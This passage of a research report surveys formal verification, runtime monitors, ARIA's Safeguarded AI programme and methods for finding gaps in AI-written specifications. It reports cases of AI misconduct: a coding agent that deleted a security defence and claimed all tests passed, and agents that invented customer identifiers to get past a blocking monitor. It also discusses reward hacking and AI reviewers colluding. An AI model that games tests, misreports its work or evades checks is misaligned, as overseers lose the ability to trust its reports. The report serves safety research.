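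Optimisation can lower the share of errors that a monitor catches. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's central corridor. The robot finds a rarely used shortcut that appears to offer a high reward. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because it has no data on the forklifts there. Delgrange proposes that the verifier track where the model is reliable and mark the shortcut as uncertified.

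That is the right kind of monitor for a system that searches, because it can raise an alarm before anything goes wrong, but it is still a research agenda. Delgrange notes that current estimates of a model's error are conservative and often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment. Current methods for verifying a system while it learns need an accurate safety model or fully known dynamics, or they don't scale to large domains.

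Monitors of this kind don't address the specification gap. The car may brake hard on a dry road and be hit from behind even though the road, the brakes and the obstacle ahead all matched the model.

### Provably compliant hardware

Monitors and controllers run on hardware, which attackers can exploit, as Rowhammer and Meltdown showed. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose extending the proofs to the hardware itself. They define provably compliant hardware as hardware that provably meets a formal specification, such as a lock that opens only for the correct key, or a GPU that runs only programs carrying a proof that they comply with the rules. A "provable meta-contract" would be secure hardware that controls who can create or change such rules.

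In the approach Dalrymple and colleagues describe, engineers would start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a physics-based proof and a protocol that reveals failure or tampering. Larger systems would rely on the proofs of their parts. A device could erase its private keys when it detects tampering, and an AI chip could be designed to work only in certain places or for a limited time.

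This would close some of the model gaps that seL4's developers have to accept. But Tegmark and Omohundro go too far when they call a violation "provably physically impossible", because the proof would apply only to a model of the physics. A proof could exclude Rowhammer only if its model of the memory chip included how reading one row disturbs its neighbours. Specification gaps would also remain, since the lock opens for a thief who has stolen the correct key.

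Tegmark and Omohundro's plan would take a large effort. It calls for a global industry standard, with operating systems that run only programs carrying proofs. They would start with nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, where the stakes are highest. Existing verified software and tamper-evident devices support parts of the plan, but they don't show that proofs can cover a large system down to its physics.

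### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the main attempt to build guaranteed-safe AI. It originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", which Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI* describes as an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The gatekeeper would provide the kind of quantitative safety guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

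ARIA (2024) divided the programme into three technical areas. The first would create the languages and tools for world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists sound over-approximation of a wide range of application domains as part of the ultimate goal. The second was machine learning, for which ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation. The third would apply the gatekeeper to real problems, and the archived calls in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* mention energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. Nine teams received funding for the third area, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

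Power-grid control illustrates the technical ambition. A direct proof that a neural network keeps a grid stable may be out of reach. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, suggests that an AI system could instead search for a certificate that is hard to find but easy to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step until the system reaches its target. Suppose a controller reduces the error $x$ in a grid's frequency to between 0.5 and 0.9 times its previous size every second. Then $V(x) = x^2$ works, because

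$$V(x_{\text{next}}) \le 0.81\, V(x).$$

The check covers every factor in the range, just as the braking proof covers every rate from 4 to 8 m/s². A fault that makes the error grow by 10% a second is outside the range, so the certificate no longer applies.

ARIA changed course in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. Many of the abilities that the machine-learning team was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive anyway. He thought he would probably have selected none of the applicants, so ARIA cancelled that area and put the £18 million into the tools.

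The applications area changed next. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the area was meant to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat interface. The plan relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that events had proved this wrong. It dropped the planned second round of funding for physical systems but let existing projects run to their scheduled end. Ammann adds that the programme also changed direction because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

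By December 2026, Ammann was the programme's director and Dalrymple its technical adviser. The programme now has two areas, tools and applications, with cybersecurity as the first application. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. A further call, due by 31 October, offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

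Some work on physical systems continues. Energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials remain possible demonstrations. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes, and is now building and testing tools with industrial partners. The revised thesis still includes among its aims runtime monitoring and a main controller with a monitor and a backup.

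ARIA's stated reasons don't include a technical failure of the remedies, so the change of direction is not evidence that the remedies don't work. But the dropped funding round could have funded tests of them on physical systems. Most of the programme's new evidence will come from software, where model gaps are usually easier to control.

### Starting with narrow domains

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend starting with tasks whose specifications are simple, such as building computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials or DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. Dalrymple's leading idea for ARIA's first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which are now often connected over the internet.

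The best evidence for this strategy comes from HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Ammann reports that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by hired testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Because the testers were looking for weaknesses, this is better evidence than a record without accidents. The main obstacle was the effort of writing proofs, which grew quickly with the size of the system. Clark Barrett, another co-author of the guaranteed-safe paper, has co-founded a company to verify software with AI. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that somebody still has to write the specifications first, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong in use.

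These guarantees suit a narrow task only if the conditions it runs in are narrow too. A login system has a small set of inputs and can refuse access when a request is uncertain. Driving also has a fairly simple core rule, but road conditions and human behaviour vary so widely that a safety margin covering all of them would make the car nearly useless. This problem would be worse for a system that manages an economy. Success with firewalls would be weak evidence that the approach can work for such a system, though verified firewalls would still be worth having.

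Even narrow specifications can be incomplete. In ARIA's interview, Dalrymple says that feedback from a proof checker is much harder for an AI system to "reward hack" than feedback from tests, because a proof has to cover all cases. However, the proof covers only the requirements somebody wrote down. A firewall that blocks all traffic satisfies a rule against passing unauthorised traffic, so the specification must also require it to pass authorised traffic. If the specification doesn't require the firewall to record attempted attacks, a search for the fastest verified firewall may well produce one without logging, and the operators would discover this only when they needed the records.

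## Methods for finding errors in specifications

A proof checker cannot detect what a specification leaves out, so people need other ways to find omissions. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help, and write that AI systems could suggest specifications, criticise proposed ones, and generate cases in which two candidates differ. Suppose one candidate for the shelf bracket limits only the stress in the steel, while another also limits how far the bracket sags. An AI system could draw a bracket that meets the first and fails the second, and ask the engineer whether she would accept it. She will probably find answering easier than listing everything she wants from a shelf.

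Several 2026 experiments test AI on finding errors in specifications. Most use software, where researchers can plant errors and count how many an AI system finds.

### Contradictions between a task and its tests

Coding agents often receive a task in ordinary language along with tests that their program must pass. If the tests contradict the description, the agent should report the problem, but many agents cheat instead. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) describes an agent whose task included a defence against a login attack. An altered test was incompatible with that defence, so the agent removed the defence and reported that all tests passed.

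Their system, SpecGuard, looks for such contradictions before the agent starts work:

1. One AI agent reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean that a computer can run.
2. A second agent translates the tests into Lean, recording the inputs and the result that each test demands.
3. A third agent writes a connector, which feeds the tests' inputs to the specification and compares the results.
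4. If a result differs from what a test demands, Lean checks a proof of the conflict.

The theorem is

$$\neg \exists f:\ \mathrm{Spec}(f) \wedge \mathrm{Test}(f),$$

which means that no program $f$ can satisfy both the specification and the tests. For example, one task asks for years in four digits, so the year 1 should appear as 0001, but an altered test demands 001. Any program that follows the specification prints 0001 and fails the test.

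Biyani and Dvijotham planted conflicts in 349 tasks from real software projects. SpecGuard detected up to 72.8% of them, with Claude Fable 5 in all three roles, and certified up to 51.1% with a proof, using GPT-5.6 Sol. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol judge the tasks directly, by majority vote over five verdicts. With that model, the two methods compare as follows:

| Result | SpecGuard | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
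| Detected the conflict | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Declared a conflicted task free of conflict | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Reached no conclusion | 34.9% | 0% |
| Raised a false alarm on the unaltered task | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard cleared far fewer faulty tasks than the judge because it often reached no conclusion, while the judge always gave a verdict; it didn't detect more conflicts. If operators held back every task SpecGuard didn't clear, they would stop about 92% of the conflicted tasks but also about 24% of the sound ones. Of 22 conflicts that arose naturally in public projects, SpecGuard detected nine (eight with proofs), cleared one and reached no conclusion on twelve.

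The proof does not establish that the Lean specification matches what people intended. An expert audited 60 certificates and judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. In one certificate, the connector reported a failed test without reading the test's requirement. The verdict happened to be right, but the same proof would have passed whatever the requirement was. Of the 99 wrong verdicts the team audited, 69% came from the connector and none from Lean's checking.

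### Conflicts and omissions

Two sets of requirements conflict when nothing can satisfy both. Removing a requirement from either set never makes them harder to satisfy together, so an omission can't create a conflict but may hide one. The engineer asked for a light bracket that holds a downward load of 500 newtons, and her calculation tested exactly that, so a check like SpecGuard's would have found no contradiction.

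A comparison can still reveal an omission that only one side has. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test checked behaviour that the description didn't specify. The right answer for these tasks is "no conclusion", which at least lets people know that the description is incomplete. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard gave that answer in 57% of its runs on these tasks, but in 32% it certified a conflict, presumably because it took the missing requirement from the existing code or made it up.

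Omissions also seem to be harder for AI reviewers to find in ordinary text. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Seven is a small number and psychology papers are not safety specifications, but the result is unsurprising because an omission leaves no incorrect sentence for a reviewer to point to.

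### Specifications written by AI

If AI systems write the specifications as well as the designs, the same misunderstanding could appear in both. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this with 903 faulty programs people had submitted to programming contests. They gave three language models each program and the contest's description of the problem, and had them write a formal specification. They did not tell the models that the program was wrong. A faulty program should fail verification against a faithful specification.

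Each model produced a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs. Most of the other specifications were malformed or failed verification for some other reason, so they did no direct harm. But in about 7% of attempts, the faulty program passed verification. Of the 185 specifications that let this happen, 74 were too weak to exclude the fault and 111 required the program's wrong behaviour. The team switched off the models' extended reasoning, so current systems may well do better.

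One remedy is to hide the program from the model that writes the specification, much as SpecGuard hides the tests. However, the verifier can then prove fewer programs correct. Of 500 correct programs, it proved 18% when the model saw both the description and the code, but only 9% when the model saw the description and the function's inputs and outputs. A specification written without the code often lacks the intermediate facts that a prover needs, such as loop invariants. Developers could address this by having one model set the requirements first, then letting another see the code and add only those facts.

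Errors can also be found by comparing several specifications, but the most common one can be wrong. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should find the last place in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, and return −1 if there is no such place. Of 30 specifications from one model, eight wrongly allowed −1 for every list and only five were correct, so a vote would have chosen the wrong specification.

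Dai and colleagues instead have the model write the specification in two specially built formal languages. The languages divide the problem up differently, so the model cannot reuse the structure of its first answer. The system accepts a specification only if a solver proves the two versions are equivalent. On one set of tasks, the chance that two wrong specifications agreed fell from 25.2% to 21.9%, and on a harder set from 10.1% to 5.7%. For most tasks, the method accepted no specification. Of the specifications it did accept, between 50% and 81% passed the team's tests for correctness, depending on the model and the tasks.

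Disagreement between the two versions was useful because it exposed a case that the description doesn't cover. One task asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word. When the second word was empty, the answer was "no" under most of the specifications in one language and "yes" under all of them in the other. Finding such gaps is the kind of help Dalrymple and colleagues had in mind, but only the person who wanted the program can decide which answer is right.

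### Shared blind spots

Models are unreliable at checking their own specifications. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3 Codex approved 49 of 191 specifications that it had written and that tests had shown to be wrong. Using a different model as the checker has limited benefit. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

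Suppose each AI reviewer misses 20% of the omissions in a specification. If their misses are independent, two reviewers both miss 4%, and five all miss about 0.03%. But if half of each reviewer's misses are omissions that no model of its kind can detect, two reviewers both miss 11%, and adding more of the same kind can't bring the figure below 10%. In Litvak's results, pooling raised the total from 71 to 93, which suggests that different systems are worth combining but that some omissions escape all of them.

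Krentsel and colleagues point out that reviewers who work from the same written requirements and the same model of the environment can all miss an error in either one. Adding reviewers or using better AI models would not remove this problem. The reviewers need outside evidence, such as a stakeholder's judgement or observations of the real system. An AI that writes specifications can also add requirements nobody wanted, such as a rule that a database should discard entries after thirty days.

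An optimiser can exploit a gap in a specification without recognising it, as the program that designed the bracket did. An AI designer could likewise produce a harmful design without recognising the harm, and a similar AI reviewer could approve it because it has the same blind spot. Deliberate cooperation, in which one AI leaves a gap for another to use, would be worse, and none of these experiments tests for it.

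### Rules for AI agents' plans

Specifications for AI agents often begin as ordinary sentences, such as "check the customer's identity before opening the account". Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review 38 studies on specifying and enforcing such rules in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. They find that when language models translate rules into formulas, the formulas are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning. For example, a formula that only requires the agent to check the customer's identity at some point is well formed, but it lets the agent open the account first.

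On one planning benchmark, 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations were well formed but only 24.8% were correct, and the best specially trained model got 34.2% correct. These models are old. On 187 short programming tasks, 96.3% of SpecGuard's specifications were provably equivalent to human-written versions. But the tasks were self-contained and clearly worded, so this is little evidence about rules for an agent with access to a company's accounts.

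A correct rule about single steps can also fail to make the whole task safe. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, a monitor blocked up to 94% of the unsafe actions of agents handling customer transactions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one approach, the agents tried others, such as inventing customer identifiers to get past an authentication check.

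Many of the tasks outside the 5% figure never finished, so the figure does not mean that 95% ended in harm. It also comes from one study of two fairly small models, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of both this finding and the translation figures as very low. Another system they review, Agent-C, replaced each forbidden action with a permitted one instead of only blocking it. With Agent-C, GPT-5 followed the rules in every case, up from 83.7%, and its task success rate rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Part of the trouble may therefore be that blocking leaves an agent with a goal and no permitted way to reach it. A specification for agents should define a safe outcome, including when the agent should give up, as well as which steps to forbid.

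### Hazard analysis

Engineers had methods for finding missing requirements long before AI could write them. In a hazard analysis, they start from the accidents they want to prevent and work back to possible causes, without assuming that the written requirements are complete. One method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), goes through every command that a controller can give and asks how it could lead to harm. For a self-driving car's brake command, the questions would be:

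- What if the car doesn't brake? It may hit an obstacle, which the specification in the earlier braking example already covered.
- What if it brakes in the wrong situation? Hard braking in front of another vehicle can cause a collision from behind, which that specification left out.
- What if it brakes too early or too late? Late braking may leave too little distance on ice.
- What if it releases the brakes too soon or holds them too long? The car may roll forward on a slope, or stay stopped on a railway crossing.

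The questions are simple, but they direct the analyst's attention to situations that nobody had written down. The analyst still has to think of the specific situation, such as a vehicle being behind.

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compares STPA with two older methods. Participants who used STPA were on average 12% more effective than those who considered how each component could fail, and 21% more effective than those who drew fault trees, which trace an accident back through combinations of causes. They also took 22 and 28 minutes longer, respectively. For systems with learned components, *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that an extended version of STPA found hazards that the standard version missed, but took more time.

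These comparisons rank the methods but don't show how many hazards all of them missed. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests finding out by comparing the causes an analysis identified with the hazards people reported over a system's lifetime, but a new kind of AI system has no such record.

Independent review can give a rough estimate in the meantime. Suppose two teams analyse the same system separately. One finds 20 missing requirements and the other 15, with 10 in common. If the second team found half of what the first team found, it probably found about half of everything, which suggests a total of

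$$\frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30.$$

The teams have found 25 omissions between them, so about five remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all omissions are equally easy to see. If both teams have the same training, or use the same AI model, their findings will overlap more and the true number remaining will be higher than the estimate.

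### Searching for counterexamples

Software can search for failures far faster than people can think of them. A model checker explores the possible states of a system and looks for a sequence of events that violates the specification. *Specula* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write the specifications and run such searches on system software without human help. When there are too many states to explore, researchers can run simulations and estimate how often the system violates the specification. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (2026) does this by splitting both the scenarios and the specification into smaller parts.

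These searches look for designs or situations that violate the written specification. Finding errors in the specification itself requires looking for bad designs that satisfy it. Krentsel and colleagues recommend having adversarial reviewers do this before deployment.

*Intent Formalization* (2026) describes a weak specification that expert reviewers rated as "strong". It was for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, and it required every element of the result to appear in both lists, without duplicates. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification. An automatic measure of completeness detected the weakness.

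Known wrong answers can also help find errors in specifications. In *Verus-SpecGym*, adding tests based on such answers cut the share of GPT-5.3 Codex's specifications that counted as correct from 77% to 58%. The tests came from programming contests, where many people had already submitted wrong answers. For a new safety specification, somebody has to invent the wrong answers, and these answers may resemble failures that the specification's writers had already considered.

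An optimiser can find designs that satisfy a specification but are wrong in ways nobody anticipated. Engineers could run their strongest search against a draft specification, without building anything, and examine the designs that score best. Exploits tend to score highly, so the top ten designs can reveal more about a specification than a hundred random ones. An engineer would notice at once if the top-scoring bracket was a thin blade, but would be much less likely to spot the flaw in a control policy for a power grid.

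When the flaw isn't visible, the engineers need another evaluator that the optimiser did not use, such as the fuller simulation that exposed the stent's crimping problems. Krentsel and colleagues propose a series of evaluators, each more realistic and more expensive than the last. For instance, engineers could test a new database with a simple mathematical model, then a simulated workload, then recorded traffic from real users, and finally a small live trial.

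A hidden evaluator is useful only while the search gets no feedback from it, because repeated attempts weaken it just as they weaken a verifier. If it catches 90% of exploits and the search tries 20 different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 88%. The hidden evaluator can also omit the same things as the first evaluator, particularly if the same team built both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists scalable ways to discover specification loopholes as a research priority, which suggests that its contributors don't consider existing methods sufficient.

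### Revising the specification after deployment

Some errors will survive all of this, so Krentsel and colleagues propose a loop in which evidence from deployment changes the requirements and the model as well as the program. When a system misbehaves, the team responsible should:

1. Preserve the evidence needed to reproduce what happened.
2. Decide whether the program, the requirements, the model, the evaluator or an operating safeguard was at fault.
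3. Revise whatever was at fault.
4. Develop and verify the program again under the revised documents.
5. Release it gradually, with limits on who can be affected, conditions for stopping, and a tested way to go back.

They would repair both the requirements and the benchmark for the key-value store that never stored its clients' values. If they corrected only the program, the next search could find the same shortcut. They might also add a monitor that compares returned values with the ones clients wrote, and they would give the new version to a few users first.

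The loop can also start before anything goes wrong. Krentsel and colleagues would have an agent that has handled thousands of refunds below $100 ask a person about its first refund above $1,000, because earlier decisions give little guidance on refunds that large. Runtime monitors can prompt similar questions when the model's assumptions fail.

This approach matches how people discover what they want, often by seeing something they don't want. But every revision requires the judgement of someone with the authority to set the requirement, and Krentsel and colleagues expect such people to become the main bottleneck. Accumulated rules can also start to contradict one another, as they did in the expert systems of earlier decades, which encoded specialists' knowledge as long lists of rules. In the aircraft designs from *ShapeBench*, correcting one exploit led the search to another, so a specification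 may still have gaps after several revisions.

### When the first failure is irreversible

Learning from failures requires that people can recover from them. Krentsel and colleagues would therefore require explicit approval from a stakeholder for any irreversible action. If nobody is available to decide, the agent should do only what people can undo, such as working on an isolated copy of the system. This is sensible when people can recognise an irreversible action in advance, but it helps less when the harm is hidden in a design that looks routine, because the approver may rely on the same incomplete specification.

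Gradual release has a similar limit. Giving a faulty database to 1% of users exposes only about 1% of the data. But if one DNA synthesiser in a small trial makes a dangerous virus, the harm isn't proportional to the size of the trial. Small trials also tend to miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 uses, a trial of 1,000 uses has about a 90% chance of missing it.

Engineers can run an AI system in "shadow" mode, where it receives real data and proposes actions that nobody carries out. This can reveal strange proposals at no risk, but engineers have to predict the consequences of each proposal with a model, which may have the same gap as the one used in the proof. Near misses are more informative because they show real consequences, but they are only available if the system can come close to disaster without reaching it.

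Another option is to write the specification so that omissions cause refusals. Omohundro, for example, suggests a list of permitted DNA sequences. If a harmless sequence is missing from the list, a laboratory can't make it, its staff will complain, and the biosafety board can review the sequence and add it. The specification can thus be corrected without anybody being harmed, whereas the first sign of a missing entry in a list of forbidden sequences could be an outbreak. A sequence that the board permits by mistake would still get through, and the method suits only tasks where people can list what they want to allow.
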